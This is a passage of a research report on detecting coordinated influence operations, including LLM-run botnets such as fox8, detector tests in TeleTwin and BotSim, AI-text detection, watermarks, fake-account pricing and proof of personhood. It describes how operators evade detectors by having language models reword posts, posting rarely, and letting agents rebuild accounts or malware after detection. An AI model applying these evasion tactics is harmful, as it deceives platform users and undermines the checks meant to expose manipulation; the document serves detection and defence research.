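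When the researchers pooled all the campaigns, that model found 70% of the operation accounts, and 95% of the accounts it flagged really were operation accounts. Operation accounts made up nearly 6% of the pool, so the model must have wrongly flagged about 0.2% of the other users. If the same error rates held on a platform with a million accounts, 1% of them fake, it would flag 7,000 fakes and about 2,200 genuine users. If only 0.1% were fake, it would flag 700 fakes and still about 2,200 genuine users.

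The test was also easier than real detection in at least one way, because the data include everything the operation accounts ever tweeted but at most 100 tweets from each comparison user. For China, the average is about 2,700 tweets per operation account and 46 per comparison user. Accounts with more tweets have more chances to overlap with one another, so the model may have partly learned to detect the difference in volume. Luceri and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups may differ in ways unrelated to the operations.

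The labels came from Twitter, which did not explain how it had identified the accounts. If Twitter looked for similar behaviour, the test partly measures how well researchers can reproduce Twitter's method. Accounts from operations that Twitter missed are either absent from the data or counted as genuine users. Independent evidence is rare, although court proceedings supplied it for the South Korean intelligence service's accounts.

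Most of the studies that Mannocci and colleagues reviewed used Twitter data, and only about ten analysed several platforms, so their thresholds may not transfer to other platforms. On Telegram, channels broadcast to subscribers and forward one another's messages. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) found that one in ten forwards there happened within about two minutes of the original post, so speed alone is weak evidence of coordination. They also tested several detectors by planting artificial campaigns in real Telegram data. The detector that compared meaning had false positives that were unevenly spread across political perspectives, and detectors that relied on identical text, links or timing failed when a campaign varied those features.

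Even Twitter, now X, has become hard to study. In 2023 the company ended free access to its data, which stopped or suspended many research projects on bots. It is uncertain how far European law will restore that access.

### Why similarity cannot identify deception

If forty members of a trade union share the same three links on the same evening because the union's newsletter asked them to, the algorithm cannot distinguish them from one operator doing the same with forty fake accounts. The table of accounts and links it receives is identical in both cases and does not show who controls the accounts, so no choice of threshold can separate them.

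Pacheco and colleagues found such a case in tweets from the 2018 US midterm elections. The largest cluster on one October day contained 404 accounts that posted the same sequences of hashtags. The tweets came from an app called Backfire Trump, which tweeted to the president on its users' behalf whenever someone died from gun violence. The app was part of a campaign for stricter gun laws, and the accounts were not a set of invented people. The researchers noted that some of the tweets' claims did not match the records of the Gun Violence Archive. They stress that their method reveals neither the intent behind the coordination nor whether the accounts are authentic.

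The base-rate problem is worse for detectors that look for clusters of accounts, because one honest campaign can cause them to flag hundreds of genuine users at once. When a detector scores accounts separately, its mistakes are scattered.

A second detector also helps less than one might expect. If it had the same error rates as the first but its mistakes were unrelated, it would narrow the 29,300 accounts flagged in the earlier example to 9,025 fakes and 396 genuine users. But the two detectors would probably make many of the same mistakes. A campaigner who shares the same links as her fellow members, for example, probably also uses their hashtags and posts on the same evenings, so both detectors would flag her.

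Nobody knows how often genuine campaigns look coordinated. Mannocci and colleagues found no research on coordination that was authentic, spontaneous and harmless. Schoch and colleagues checked the German vaccination campaign #allesindenArm and found that it did not look coordinated, but a group that uses an app or a newsletter could easily look that way.

Researchers who find a suspicious cluster of accounts often run them through a bot detector, such as Botometer, to check whether they are authentic. This reintroduces the detector's errors, and the detector measures automation rather than deception.

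Deception and harm are also separate matters. Mannocci and colleagues point out that activists in the Arab Spring hid their identities from governments that might have punished them. In June 2020, teenagers organised on TikTok to reserve tickets for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa that they did not intend to attend. This inflated the expected attendance and contributed to rows of empty seats. Facebook's head of security said the company would not have treated this as coordinated inauthentic behaviour, because the teenagers had neither used fake accounts nor tried to mislead Facebook's users.

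Platforms can disagree about the same network. Google and Twitter classed Spamouflage, a Chinese propaganda campaign against Hong Kong's pro-democracy movement, as an influence or information operation. Reddit considered the content poor and one-sided but did not think it broke the rules.

### From a cluster to an operator

Attribution means identifying the organisation behind a set of accounts and, if possible, its aims. Investigators can use similarity scores to find accounts to examine, but they need other kinds of evidence for attribution.

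Detection partly depends on reading the accounts closely, and Pacheco and colleagues recommend inspecting every suspicious cluster by hand. In one cluster they found, six accounts had taken turns using seven names, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt. The accounts seemed to be collecting money from both sides, which genuine supporters of either side would be unlikely to do.

The wording of comments can also help identify who organised them. Mannocci and colleagues describe a system that looks for sudden bursts of hostile comments under a YouTube video and compares their wording with that of communities on Reddit and the message board 4chan, to work out which community planned the attack. The system can identify a community but not the individuals in it, and an outsider could cause a false match by imitating the community's slang.

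The strongest evidence of coordination usually comes from outside the posts. Platforms have information about their accounts that the public cannot see, which is one reason Mannocci and colleagues want researchers to work more closely with platforms. Tips can also help, as when US law enforcement alerted Facebook to the Russian network in Ukraine.

Outside researchers usually have only public posts to work from. With these, they can often show that accounts acted together, and sometimes that the people behind them lied about who they were, but they can rarely show who was paying.

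## Detection when language models write the posts

Many coordination detectors look for shortcuts that older operations took, such as posting the same message from every account. Operators can use a language model to write a different version for each account with almost no extra effort. But better writing does little to hide who runs the accounts, what they link to or whom they follow.

### A botnet that posted its own error messages

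In the months after ChatGPT's release, its refusals often contained the phrase "as an AI language model". For *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) searched Twitter for the phrase and found 9,112 accounts that had posted it by April 2023. In a sample of 100, about three-quarters seemed to be people sharing ChatGPT's output. Some of the others kept linking to the same three websites, and a search for those links led to a network of 1,140 accounts that mostly promoted cryptocurrency. The researchers named it fox8, after one of the sites.

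The operator had apparently connected ChatGPT to the accounts without checking its output, a mistake few operators are likely to repeat. As a result, when ChatGPT refused a request, the account tweeted the refusal. Of 1,205 such tweets, 81% were refusals to write something harmful or hateful.

Individually, the accounts looked human. Most were over seven years old, and many posted stolen selfies. Botometer, a bot detector from Yang and Menczer's university, flagged almost none of them. OpenAI's detector of AI-written text gave them somewhat higher scores than it gave human accounts. But when the researchers tried it on 1,986 randomly chosen accounts, it flagged 815. They checked the 250 highest scorers by hand and found only a few that looked suspicious. The detector had given high scores to tweets as short as "thank you" and "amen".

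As a group, the accounts looked much less natural. Each followed about 13 others in the network, with little variation, whereas real users' follower counts vary enormously. Any two fox8 accounts were about 12 times as likely to have exchanged replies as two accounts from a comparison group that had also tweeted the phrase. Yang and Menczer conclude that coordination detectors could find the network. However, they did not run one, and the accounts' most obvious similarity, their links, was the basis on which they had been selected.

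### Repeated text and timing

TeleTwin tests more directly how rewording affects coordination detectors. Antonakaki and Ioannidis hid each of their invented campaigns among up to 195 real Telegram channels. A typical campaign used ten fake channels. Each fake channel copied the style of a real one and published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus four that promoted a fictional claim, such as a rumour that an invented relief group was diverting aid.

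The table shows the AUC of four detectors, where 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Campaign | Identical text | Same posting times | Similar wording | Similar meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same text, posted within five minutes | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, posted within five minutes | 0.41 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, spread over six hours | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Half in Russian, spread over six hours | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
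| Vague claim, reworded, one post a day | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Vague claim, each channel in its own voice, one post a day | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

A fifth detector, which looked for shared links, worked perfectly when the campaign posts had one and was useless otherwise. Real operators do not always hide signs of coordination. For example, articles published almost simultaneously helped to expose the French agency's 70 news sites.

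Comparing the meaning of posts was effective against every campaign that posted its claim four times a day, even when half the channels wrote in another language. Against campaigns that posted once a day, the method was much less useful than its AUC suggests. An analyst who checked the ten highest-scoring channels would have found one campaign channel on average in the first of these campaigns, and usually none in the second.

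The scoring rule explains why. For two channels with *c* matching posts between them, and *n₁* and *n₂* posts in total, the strength of the tie is

w = c / √(n₁n₂)

Dividing by volume keeps large news channels from appearing coordinated just because they cover the same events. A channel's score is the sum of its five strongest ties. Over two weeks, a campaign channel with four claim posts and ten cover posts a day publishes 196 posts, of which 56 push the claim. If each of those 56 matches one post from every partner, the tie is 56/196 ≈ 0.29 and the score is about 1.4. With one claim post a day and the same number of cover posts, the tie is 14/154 ≈ 0.09 and the score is about 0.45. In the first week of July 2025, one in ten of the real channels that the researchers measured scored above 0.44, so many real channels would have scored about as high as the quieter campaign.

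Lowering the threshold catches the quiet campaigns but also many real channels. To find eight of the ten channels in the last campaign in the table, the detector had to flag about 17% of the 195 real channels, or roughly 32. It flagged 27% of the channels aligned with Iran, 2% of the Palestinian and Arab channels, and none of the Israeli ones. Some of these groups are small, but channels that relay the same agencies' reports were clearly more likely to be flagged.

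### A simulated Telegram

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulation in which a campaign could influence other channels. They had collected everything the 195 real channels posted from March to August 2025. This came to 1.07 million messages, of which about a fifth concerned the conflicts between Israel, Gaza and Iran. They used March to May to set up 100 simulated channels and kept the later months for testing. Each simulated channel received its real counterpart's description, eight of its posts and its usual forwarding sources. The expected number of messages in a given hour was

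messages per active day × share of days active × share of messages sent at that hour

A channel would average 1.8 messages in the 9 a.m. hour if it were active on 90% of days, sent 20 messages on each active day and sent a tenth of its messages in that hour. An open model, Qwen2.5-72B, wrote the posts and selected what to forward. The researchers had to set a fixed forwarding rate because small changes in the instructions moved it between 2% and 24%.

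The simulation followed the daily rise and fall in coverage of the conflict fairly well, with a correlation of 0.86, compared with 0.64 for a simple statistical model. It badly underestimated the jump in coverage on 13 June, when war broke out between Iran and Israel. Simulated coverage doubled, while real coverage rose more than tenfold.

Every detector failed inside the simulation. Comparing posts by meaning had perfectly identified a reworded campaign in the real data, but here it reached an AUC of only about 0.6. This was partly because the campaign's channels published more cover posts, but mainly because the ordinary channels all ran on one model and sounded alike. Their typical similarity score was about 40 times that of the real channels. These results are a poor guide to Telegram today, but if millions of genuine users let a few chatbots write their posts, real discussion could also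 become more uniform, making campaigns harder to detect.

### Profiles and network position

Qiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *BotSim*, tested detectors that judge accounts. They combined 1,907 real Reddit accounts with 1,000 simulated ones run by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which had instructions to spread disinformation while discussing ordinary news. The researchers gave the simulated accounts realistic numbers of posts and comments. They then trained 11 types of detector on these data and on five older collections of Twitter accounts. The table gives the accuracy of four detectors on three of the collections:

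| What the detector uses | Cresci-15 | TwiBot-20 | BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile and activity figures (random forest) | 97% | 85% | 76% |
| Posts (neural network) | 96% | 71% | 51% |
| Posts and profile (neural network) | 95% | 85% | 68% |
| Profile, posts and links to other accounts (graph neural network) | 99% | 87% | 90% |

The figures in the middle rows make the detectors look better than they were. Labelling every account human would have been right 66% of the time on the BotSim data. Detectors that read only the posts did worse than that, and adding the profile barely helped. Retraining did not solve the problem, because the detectors had already been trained on examples of these accounts. Some of the drop in accuracy may come from the change of platform, since the older collections came from Twitter.

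The graph neural network, which judges an account partly by its neighbours, seems to have remained effective. But Qiao and colleagues found that a flaw in their data had helped it. They had collected the human comments beforehand, so no person in the data replied to a bot. When they reversed some links to imitate such replies, accuracy fell at first. People rarely replied to bots in the older Twitter data either, but the Zurich team's accounts on r/ChangeMyView drew replies from real users, as well as deltas, which users award to comments that change their view. Network position is probably less useful for detecting bots that people talk to than bots they ignore.

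*TRACE-Bot* (2026), a detector that combines text with behaviour, outperformed earlier methods on both the fox8 and BotSim datasets. The fox8 botnet was unusually careless and the BotSim one was simulated, so these results give little evidence of how well the detector would work against a competent real operation.

### Shared infrastructure

Language models have the least effect on what an operator must buy or rent. The three fox8 websites had different names but shared an IP address, the number that identifies a machine on the internet, and their owner had registered all three within two days. Networks of agents also need accounts, phone numbers, servers and someone to pay for them. Neither BotSim nor TeleTwin includes records of this infrastructure, so the case for using it in detection rests on investigations and common sense rather than measured accuracy. Shared infrastructure can also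 have an innocent explanation, since thousands of unrelated websites can use the same hosting company.

### Recognising AI-written posts

Detectors of AI-written text now work very well on long documents. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested general-purpose models and specialised detectors on documents averaging 751 words. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-written documents and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human-written ones. The commercial detector Pangram, whose maker employs one of the researchers, did about as well.

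In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) had two open models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users in 17 languages. On single posts, which may have only 20 words, existing detectors had AUCs of 0.60 to 0.70. Detectors trained on the new data reached 0.97, but only about 0.72 on tweets from fox8, which came from a different model and platform. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) also reports that detectors score almost perfectly on familiar material but much worse on new topics or models.

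Judging a whole account is easier than judging a single post. When Trokhymovych and colleagues averaged the scores of each account's posts, their best detector's AUC on fox8 rose to 0.99, and 20 posts per account were enough for about 0.97. If the errors on different posts are independent, averaging 20 of them cuts the random error by a factor of √20, or about 4.5. However, the fox8 comparison favors the detector because its human tweets were written years before ChatGPT existed. The researchers warn that their detector may struggle with more advanced bots and say that nobody should use it to ban accounts automatically.

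*CrisisFake* (Zhou and Zhan, 2026) reports far worse results on posts about disasters. Zhou and Zhan took 3,000 real posts and made three more versions of each: one that an AI had only proofread, one that an AI had written from the same facts, and a more emotional rewrite of the AI-written version. They counted the original and proofread posts as human. Across 14 detector set-ups, AUCs ranged from 0.40 to 0.52. At a threshold strict enough to avoid flagging most human posts, the best set-up caught 3.6% of the AI-written ones.

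Training one detector on other disaster posts raised its AUC to 0.82, but it seems to have relied partly on surface features such as hashtags, punctuation and length. Its AUC was 0.73 at distinguishing original human posts from factual AI ones, while a crude classifier that used only seven such features reached 0.78. When the researchers evened out those features, the trained detector's AUC on that comparison fell to 0.59.

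Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would not be enough to identify fake accounts, because real people also use chatbots to correct their grammar or write in a second language. The detector Pangram labelled 770 of 1,559 recently published peer reviews as AI-generated, and those reviews came from real scientists. A platform that removed every AI-written post would silence many genuine users.

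Desai and colleagues try to separate who wrote the words from who had the ideas. On texts with human ideas and AI prose, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 classified the ideas as human 99% of the time and the prose as AI-written 81% of the time. This distinction could protect a student who used a chatbot to polish an essay. It is much less useful to a platform looking for influence operations, because the ideas behind them often come from a human manager.

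### Watermarks and provenance marks

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a model leaves in its text so that the text can be identified later. In one common design, a secret key splits the vocabulary in half before each word, and the model favours one half. Someone with the key can then count how many words come from the favoured half. The share should be about 50% in ordinary text and higher in watermarked text.

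Detection is again harder with short posts. Suppose 70% of the words come from the favoured half. A 200-word text would then contain 140 of them, compared with the 100 expected by chance, and fewer than one in ten million human texts would contain that many by luck. A 20-word post would contain 14, compared with an expected 10, and about 6% of human posts contain that many by luck. Pooling ten posts from one account would recover most of the lost certainty, provided the same model wrote them all.

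A company can mark provenance by attaching to a file a signed record of what made it, or by keeping its own log of what its model produced and letting others check content against it. An attached record is of little use when someone copies a sentence into a post, because the record stays with the file.

All these methods need the model's maker or the platform to cooperate. Zhou and Zhan add that editing or paraphrasing may weaken the signals. Yang and Menczer point out that operators who run open models on their own computers can remove a watermark, so a missing watermark is not evidence that a person wrote the post. A watermark shows which tool produced the text, but an ordinary user may have used the same tool as a propagandist.

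### Whether hiding coordination costs influence

Published simulations support only parts of the reasonable argument that coordinated agents lose influence when they try to avoid detection. The argument is that, however varied their voices, agents used to make a position look popular have to keep expressing it where the same people will notice, which leaves a detectable pattern. If they express it less often or in fewer places, they become harder to find but should also have less effect.

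TeleTwin supports the part about detection. Giving each channel its own voice did not hide a campaign that posted four times a day, but slowing it to one post a day largely did. At four posts a day, 10 to 15 ordinary simulated channels restated the campaign's claim in their own posts when they followed its channels, and none did when the campaign had no followers. Antonakaki and Ioannidis did not test how many would restate the claim at one post a day, when they would see it a quarter as often.

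In the simulation by Orlando and colleagues, a campaign post started a cascade of 3.8 posts on average when the agents only shared a goal, and 4.6 when they planned together. Their posts were already so similar without joint planning that planning hardly changed the wording, so the extra reach cannot have come from more repetitive text. No group of agents was told to avoid detection, so it is unknown how much reach they would lose by trying to avoid it.

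However, in an experiment by Zerback and Töpfl, two forged comments under a news item were enough to shift readers' perceptions of public opinion, and two comments give a similarity detector very little to compare. An operator who wants to sway one town's Facebook group may therefore lose very little influence by posting rarely, while one who wants to change a national norm has to repeat the work in hundreds of places, which gives investigators far more to compare. A proper test would vary how often agents post and how much they conceal, then measure both detection and the effect on human readers.

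### What platforms, AI companies and researchers can see

Each group of investigators has a different part of the evidence:

| | What they can see | What they usually miss |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms | Login addresses, devices, deleted posts and reactions on their own service | The instructions behind a post, and the operation's accounts elsewhere |
| AI companies | Prompts, drafts and plans, sometimes for several platforms at once | What happens after posting, and work done with other companies' models or open ones |
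| Outside researchers | Public posts, links and website registrations across platforms | Login records, prompts and data that platforms withhold |

A platform has the best chance of showing that one operator controls forty accounts, because it can see them log in from the same device. An AI company may know the purpose of those accounts before they post anything. It can also see when one customer asks for forty versions of the same complaint, which would look like separate opinions once posted.

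AI now gives outsiders some evidence of where a text came from. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 could name the company behind nearly all stories, news articles and opinion pieces written by models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. An investigator could use this to decide which company to ask for records. The model named the right company for only 35% of texts written by models from eight other companies, several of which release open models. The same ability puts genuine users who rely on pseudonyms at risk, since the model also named the account behind 31% of recent Reddit comments from the text alone.

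However, outsiders are losing access to older kinds of evidence. Platforms have made account data other than the text of posts hard to obtain, which is partly why Trokhymovych and colleagues built a detector that needs only the text. Yang and Menczer warned that their search for fox8 might be impossible to repeat because Twitter had ended free access to its data.

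## What platforms and AI companies can do

Even an operator whose posts evade every detector needs accounts to publish them, and accounts cost money. Platforms can raise that cost, remove accounts, limit their reach or tell readers more about them. AI companies can cut operators off from their models. Few of these measures have been tested in the field, and the best evidence is about cheap accounts that deliver bought likes and comments, not agents that hold conversations.

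### The price of a fake account

Most platforms text a code to a phone number when someone registers. Vendors with thousands of SIM cards will receive the code for a fee and pass it on. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2025) introduced an index of the daily price of this service for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. One of the researchers, Jon Roozenbeek, told The Jerusalem Post that the costs were "absolutely trivial".

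The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives the average price of an account verification in the year to July 2025. It was $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers have to show photo ID. It was $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the UK and $0.08 in Russia.

What a network costs to run also depends on how long its accounts last:

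daily cost = accounts × price ÷ lifetime in days

- 1,000 accounts at $0.30 that last 30 days: 1,000 × 0.30 / 30 = $10 a day
- 1,000 accounts at $5 that last 3 days: 1,000 × 5 / 3 ≈ $1,667 a day

The second network costs 167 times as much. The higher price accounts for a factor of about 17 and the shorter lifetime for a factor of 10, so a platform gains most by both raising the price and shortening the lifetime. Running the second network for a year at $1,667 a day costs about $608,000, which a government could afford but a small firm probably could not.

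The two prices in the example are close to the American and Japanese ones, but an operator doesn't have to pay the Japanese price to reach Japanese readers. On Facebook, an account registered with a cheap Russian or British number can post about any country's politics. On WhatsApp and Telegram, other users can see the phone number and therefore its country. Verifications for these apps cost more, about $1.02 for WhatsApp and $0.89 for Telegram, and their prices rose by an average of 15% and 12% respectively in the 30 days before 61 national elections. Prices for Facebook and Instagram showed no link with elections. The researchers think prices rose because influence operations were buying local numbers, but the price data alone cannot identify the buyers.

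Platforms can make fake accounts more expensive by rejecting virtual phone numbers, which companies sell in bulk over the internet and which often carry data that identifies them as virtual. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts worked with one large vendor and over 90% with another. They attribute much of the gap to the difference between virtual and physical SIMs. If a vendor charges for failed attempts, a 21% success rate raises the cost of a working account from $0.30 to $1.43. Rejecting virtual numbers also locks out genuine users who have no other kind.

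One SIM card can also serve hundreds of platforms, so no single platform's rules determine the card's cost per account. *Identity Amortization* (2026) examines more generally what one more identity costs an attacker who shares resources between identities. Police can target the shared resource itself, as they did in October 2025 when they seized the servers of a SIM farm described in ThaiCERT's *Europol Dismantles SIM Farm Network Supporting Over 49 Million Fake Accounts Worldwide*.

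### What platforms do about bought engagement

NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, in Riga, tests platforms by buying fake engagement on them. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) reports the latest round. Between September and November 2025, the researchers put 126 non-political posts on seven platforms. They paid ten vendors a total of €252 for roughly 17,600 comments, 37,800 likes, 16,000 shares and 27,700 views, which came from 30,011 accounts.

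Five weeks later, the platforms had removed an average of 50.4% of those accounts, compared with 13% in 2024. The improvement was very uneven. The first two columns below come from the test, and the other two apply the cost formula to them:

| Platform | Price of an account, in euro cents | Accounts removed after five weeks | Implied average lifetime, in days | Daily cost of 1,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
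| VKontakte | 71.5 | 96% | 11 | €66 |
| Bluesky | 11.6 | 55% | 44 | €2.65 |
| YouTube | 6.7 | 55% | 44 | €1.53 |
| Facebook | 8.6 | 39% | 71 | €1.21 |
| X | 1.3 | 82% | 20 | €0.64 |
| TikTok | 7.2 | 4% | 857 | €0.08 |
| Instagram | 0.8 | 22% | 141 | €0.06 |

The lifetime estimates assume that a platform removes the same fraction of the remaining accounts every day. If a share *s* survives for 35 days, the average lifetime is 35 / (−ln *s*), which for X is 35 / (−ln 0.18) ≈ 20 days. The TikTok figure extrapolates from five weeks of data to more than two years, so it is only a rough estimate. The accounts were also crude amplifiers, and accounts with convincing histories would cost more and probably last longer.

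In a test by Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, X removed four in five fake accounts, but replacements were so cheap that maintaining a thousand would cost less than a euro a day. On VKontakte, the Russian network, it would cost about a hundred times as much. The researchers say VKontakte's results would fit a wider effort to strengthen digital control, but that their test cannot establish the cause. VKontakte already requires advertisers to pass a government-run identity check. Dissidents may also find it hard to stay anonymous on a platform where fake accounts are expensive.

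Removing an account doesn't necessarily remove its likes. VKontakte deleted 96% of the accounts behind bought engagement, but 70% of the engagement was still there after four weeks, so users still saw most of the false popularity. The share that remained was 43% on X, 79% on Facebook and 100% on Bluesky. NATO StratCom COE reports that in the 2019 round, four in five bought engagements were still online after four weeks.

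Reports from users achieved little. Within five days of the researchers reporting a sample of the surviving accounts, Facebook had removed nearly a quarter of its accounts in the sample and X had removed 2.5%. TikTok removed the fake engagement from posts the researchers showed it but left similar engagement on other posts.

An operator can also pay the platform itself to distribute a post. The team bought ready-made advertising accounts and got 206,234 views for €130. They also ordered fake comments on the advertisements. TikTok let none through and Facebook almost none, while Instagram carried more than three times as many as ordered.

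Researchers connected GPT-4o to an image generator and a commercial posting service to see how much of the work an operator could automate. After the initial set-up, the system wrote, illustrated and published posts on all the platforms without human help. Bought engagement arrived faster on AI-generated posts than on handmade ones on X and Instagram, but more slowly on Facebook, YouTube and VKontakte. These mixed results don't show that platforms treat AI-written posts more strictly.

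### Proof of personhood

Fake accounts are cheap partly because one person can hold any number of phone numbers. Proof of personhood replaces the number with something each person can get only once. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, set out how this could work without revealing anyone's name:

1. An issuer, such as a tax authority, checks that an applicant is a real person and has not already received a credential. The evidence includes something that happened offline, such as an appointment to get a passport.
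2. The applicant stores the credential on a phone.
3. When she joins a forum, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of cryptography showing that she holds a valid credential and nothing else about her.
4. The forum receives a pseudonym that is always the same for her there but different on every other site. It can refuse her a second account, or keep her out after a ban, without learning who she is. The issuer cannot see where she uses the credential.

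Any such system needs someone to vouch for people. *Identity Amortization* recounts the computer scientist John Douceur's result that, without a central authority, a network cannot in general stop one participant from posing as many.

Adler and colleagues prefer several credential issuers to one, so that no single government or company decides who can speak. But having several issuers loosens the limit on how many accounts one person can have. If a forum accepts five issuers and allows three accounts per credential, one person can have 15 verified accounts, and an operator needs 67 people to run a thousand.

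Proof-of-personhood schemes don't look at what an account writes, so better language models do not weaken them directly. Their weak point is that people can sell or lend their credentials. The best-documented case is Idena, a cryptocurrency network that required members to prove periodically that they were unique humans. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) found that "puppeteers" soon controlled hidden pools of members, in the best cases paying them to take the test. *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood* (Ohlhaver and Nikulin, 2024) reports that by May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of the accounts. The check had worked as designed, since each of these accounts had a real human behind it, but the puppeteers made the decisions.

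Idena paid rewards to its members, which gave puppeteers a reason to collect accounts. A discussion forum would not give them that reason, but a political operator has a different one and could rent a credential for an agent to use. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that such systems' guarantees hold only if nobody can resell or share the credentials and automated agents cannot generate them.

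Renting would still be much more expensive than buying phone verifications. CryptoSlate's *Worldcoin faces privacy concerns as iris scan black market emerges* relays a report that people bought iris scans for as little as $30. This is a weak source for the price, but at $30 each, a thousand credentials would cost $30,000. That is $82 a day if they last a year, or $10,000 a day if the platform bans their holders after three days. A ban is more effective against these credentials because the person behind one cannot simply get another from the same issuer.

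The iris scans were for World, the largest commercial attempt at proof of personhood. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, co-founded it. Its device, the Orb, photographs a person's face and irises. World also accepts a government ID or a selfie, and each business chooses the level of proof it requires, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). A business that accepts selfies gets much less protection, because AI can fake them.

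World has recently grown mostly on services where people do not discuss politics. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) reports that Zoom's business customers gained access to it in October 2026. *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure* (Dina, 2026) also names Tinder and the document-signing service Docusign. *TwoStepDemocracy* (2026) judged in June that proof of personhood was not yet widespread, and that the EU's digital identity wallet, a possible alternative for EU citizens, was still in development. So there is no field test of what happens to political discussion when a large social network adopts proof of personhood.

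Verification could do genuine users considerable harm. Adler and colleagues cite a figure of around 850 million people who have no official identity document, and a hostile government could withhold credentials from its critics. Adler and colleagues also worry that readers would discount anyone who chose not to verify. A dissident who fears the system might leak her name would then have to choose between that risk and being ignored.

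Companies that collect biometrics also create risks. Biometric Update reports that Chile's authorities acted against World over the collection of children's biometrics. The privacy group EPIC objects to paying poor people for their scans, and quotes a bus terminal worker in Nairobi who had heard about the money and said it would help.

Even a system that perfectly prevented one person from posing as forty would miss cyborg propaganda, because the accounts belong to real people who are posting from one person's script.

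### Takedowns and returning networks

Platforms' best-known response is to remove a whole network at once. The value of doing so depends on how many people the network has already reached. *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* (Appel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses Meta's records to study the reach of 49 networks that the company had removed. Some pursued political goals, and others used politics to earn money from clicks. Several of the researchers worked at Meta, and the company decided which accounts belonged to a network.

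Between June 2020 and February 2021, the networks' posts reached at least 37 million American adults on Facebook, or 15% of active users. Three networks accounted for over 70% of the people reached, mainly because ordinary users reshared their posts. Among study participants who saw any of these posts in the last weeks before the election, the posts made up an average of 0.3% of the political content they saw. Meta discovered some of the networks only after the election.

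The concentration is encouraging for platforms, since catching three networks early would have prevented most of the reach. But it also shows the limits of raising the price of fake accounts. One network from Kosovo had a hijacked comedy Page and six fake accounts, and ordinary users reshared its posts hundreds of thousands of times. The network needed the Page's audience, and six accounts would cost only $30 even at $5 each.

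How quickly a network returns depends on what it has lost. Replacing 500 bare X accounts at 1.3 cents each would cost €6.50. Real followers take much longer to replace, so removing the Iranian accounts with tens of thousands of followers probably did more damage than removing thousands of accounts that nobody followed. The NATO test counted the accounts that disappeared but not the vendors' replacements, so it doesn't show how long networks typically take to return.

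LLM agents could shorten the time between a takedown and the operation's return. An agent's persona and memories are files on the operator's computer, so they survive when a platform deletes the account. Agents might also automate the return, as they already have in computer espionage. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian operation whose agents checked whether security products had detected its malware, then rebuilt it until it was no longer detected. An influence operation could similarly use agents to learn which accounts a platform removes and adjust the next batch.

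Takedowns do the most harm to genuine users whom a platform removes by mistake, and outsiders need data to judge how often that happens. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that, as of January 2026, TikTok was the most open about its enforcement and published detailed disclosures on covert influence operations. Meta published removal figures for Facebook but not for Instagram, and X's latest report covered 2024.

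### Rate limits and fees

A rate limit caps how often an account can post, reply or like. It works whether a person or a model wrote the text, but an operator can get around it by using more accounts. An operator who wants to post 10,000 comments a day needs 200 accounts if each is limited to 50 comments a day, and 2,000 if the limit is 5. At the cheap end of the earlier example, the stricter limit raises the daily cost from $2 to $20, and at the expensive end from $333 to $3,333. Rate limits are therefore much more useful on platforms where accounts are already expensive.

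Posting limits do little against an operator who posts rarely, and a couple of forged comments can be enough to shift readers' impressions. Strict limits also restrict real people when they have the most to say, for example when a resident is answering questions about a flood.

Making accounts harder to register has similar strengths and weaknesses. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues built software that opened accounts automatically. TikTok and YouTube let it register without a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block software. X and Instagram usually required one, which the researchers sent to a commercial solving service. Facebook and Bluesky immediately suspended the automated accounts, although Bluesky had let the team open accounts by hand without difficulty.

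Schroeder and colleagues suggest a symbolic subscription fee. At a dollar a month, a thousand accounts would cost an extra $33 a day, more than three times the cost of the cheap network in the first example. Genuine users would also have to pay, and some cannot pay online.

### Ranking and like counts

A platform that suspects an account but is not sure can leave the account up and give its likes less weight when ranking posts. Schroeder and colleagues recommend this discounting both for ranking and for sharing advertising revenue. If the suspicion is wrong, discounting does the user much less harm than a ban would.

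The detector in the earlier example flagged 9,500 of 10,000 fake accounts, along with 19,800 genuine users. Suppose every account gives one like. If the platform bans everyone flagged, 500 fake likes remain and 19,800 people lose their accounts. If it counts flagged accounts' likes at half weight instead, nobody loses an account, but the fake likes still count as 5,250, so the platform removes half as much of the manipulation.

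Another advantage of discounting is that a buyer can see whether the likes arrived but not whether the ranking algorithm counted them. Agents that track each post's reach could still work this out by trial and error. Secrecy also harms genuine users who are flagged, because they can hardly appeal a penalty they don't know about.

In an experiment by Muchnik and colleagues, a single false upvote raised a comment's final rating, which suggests that early votes are worth protecting. The experiment does not show how much of this effect a platform could prevent by discounting fake votes.

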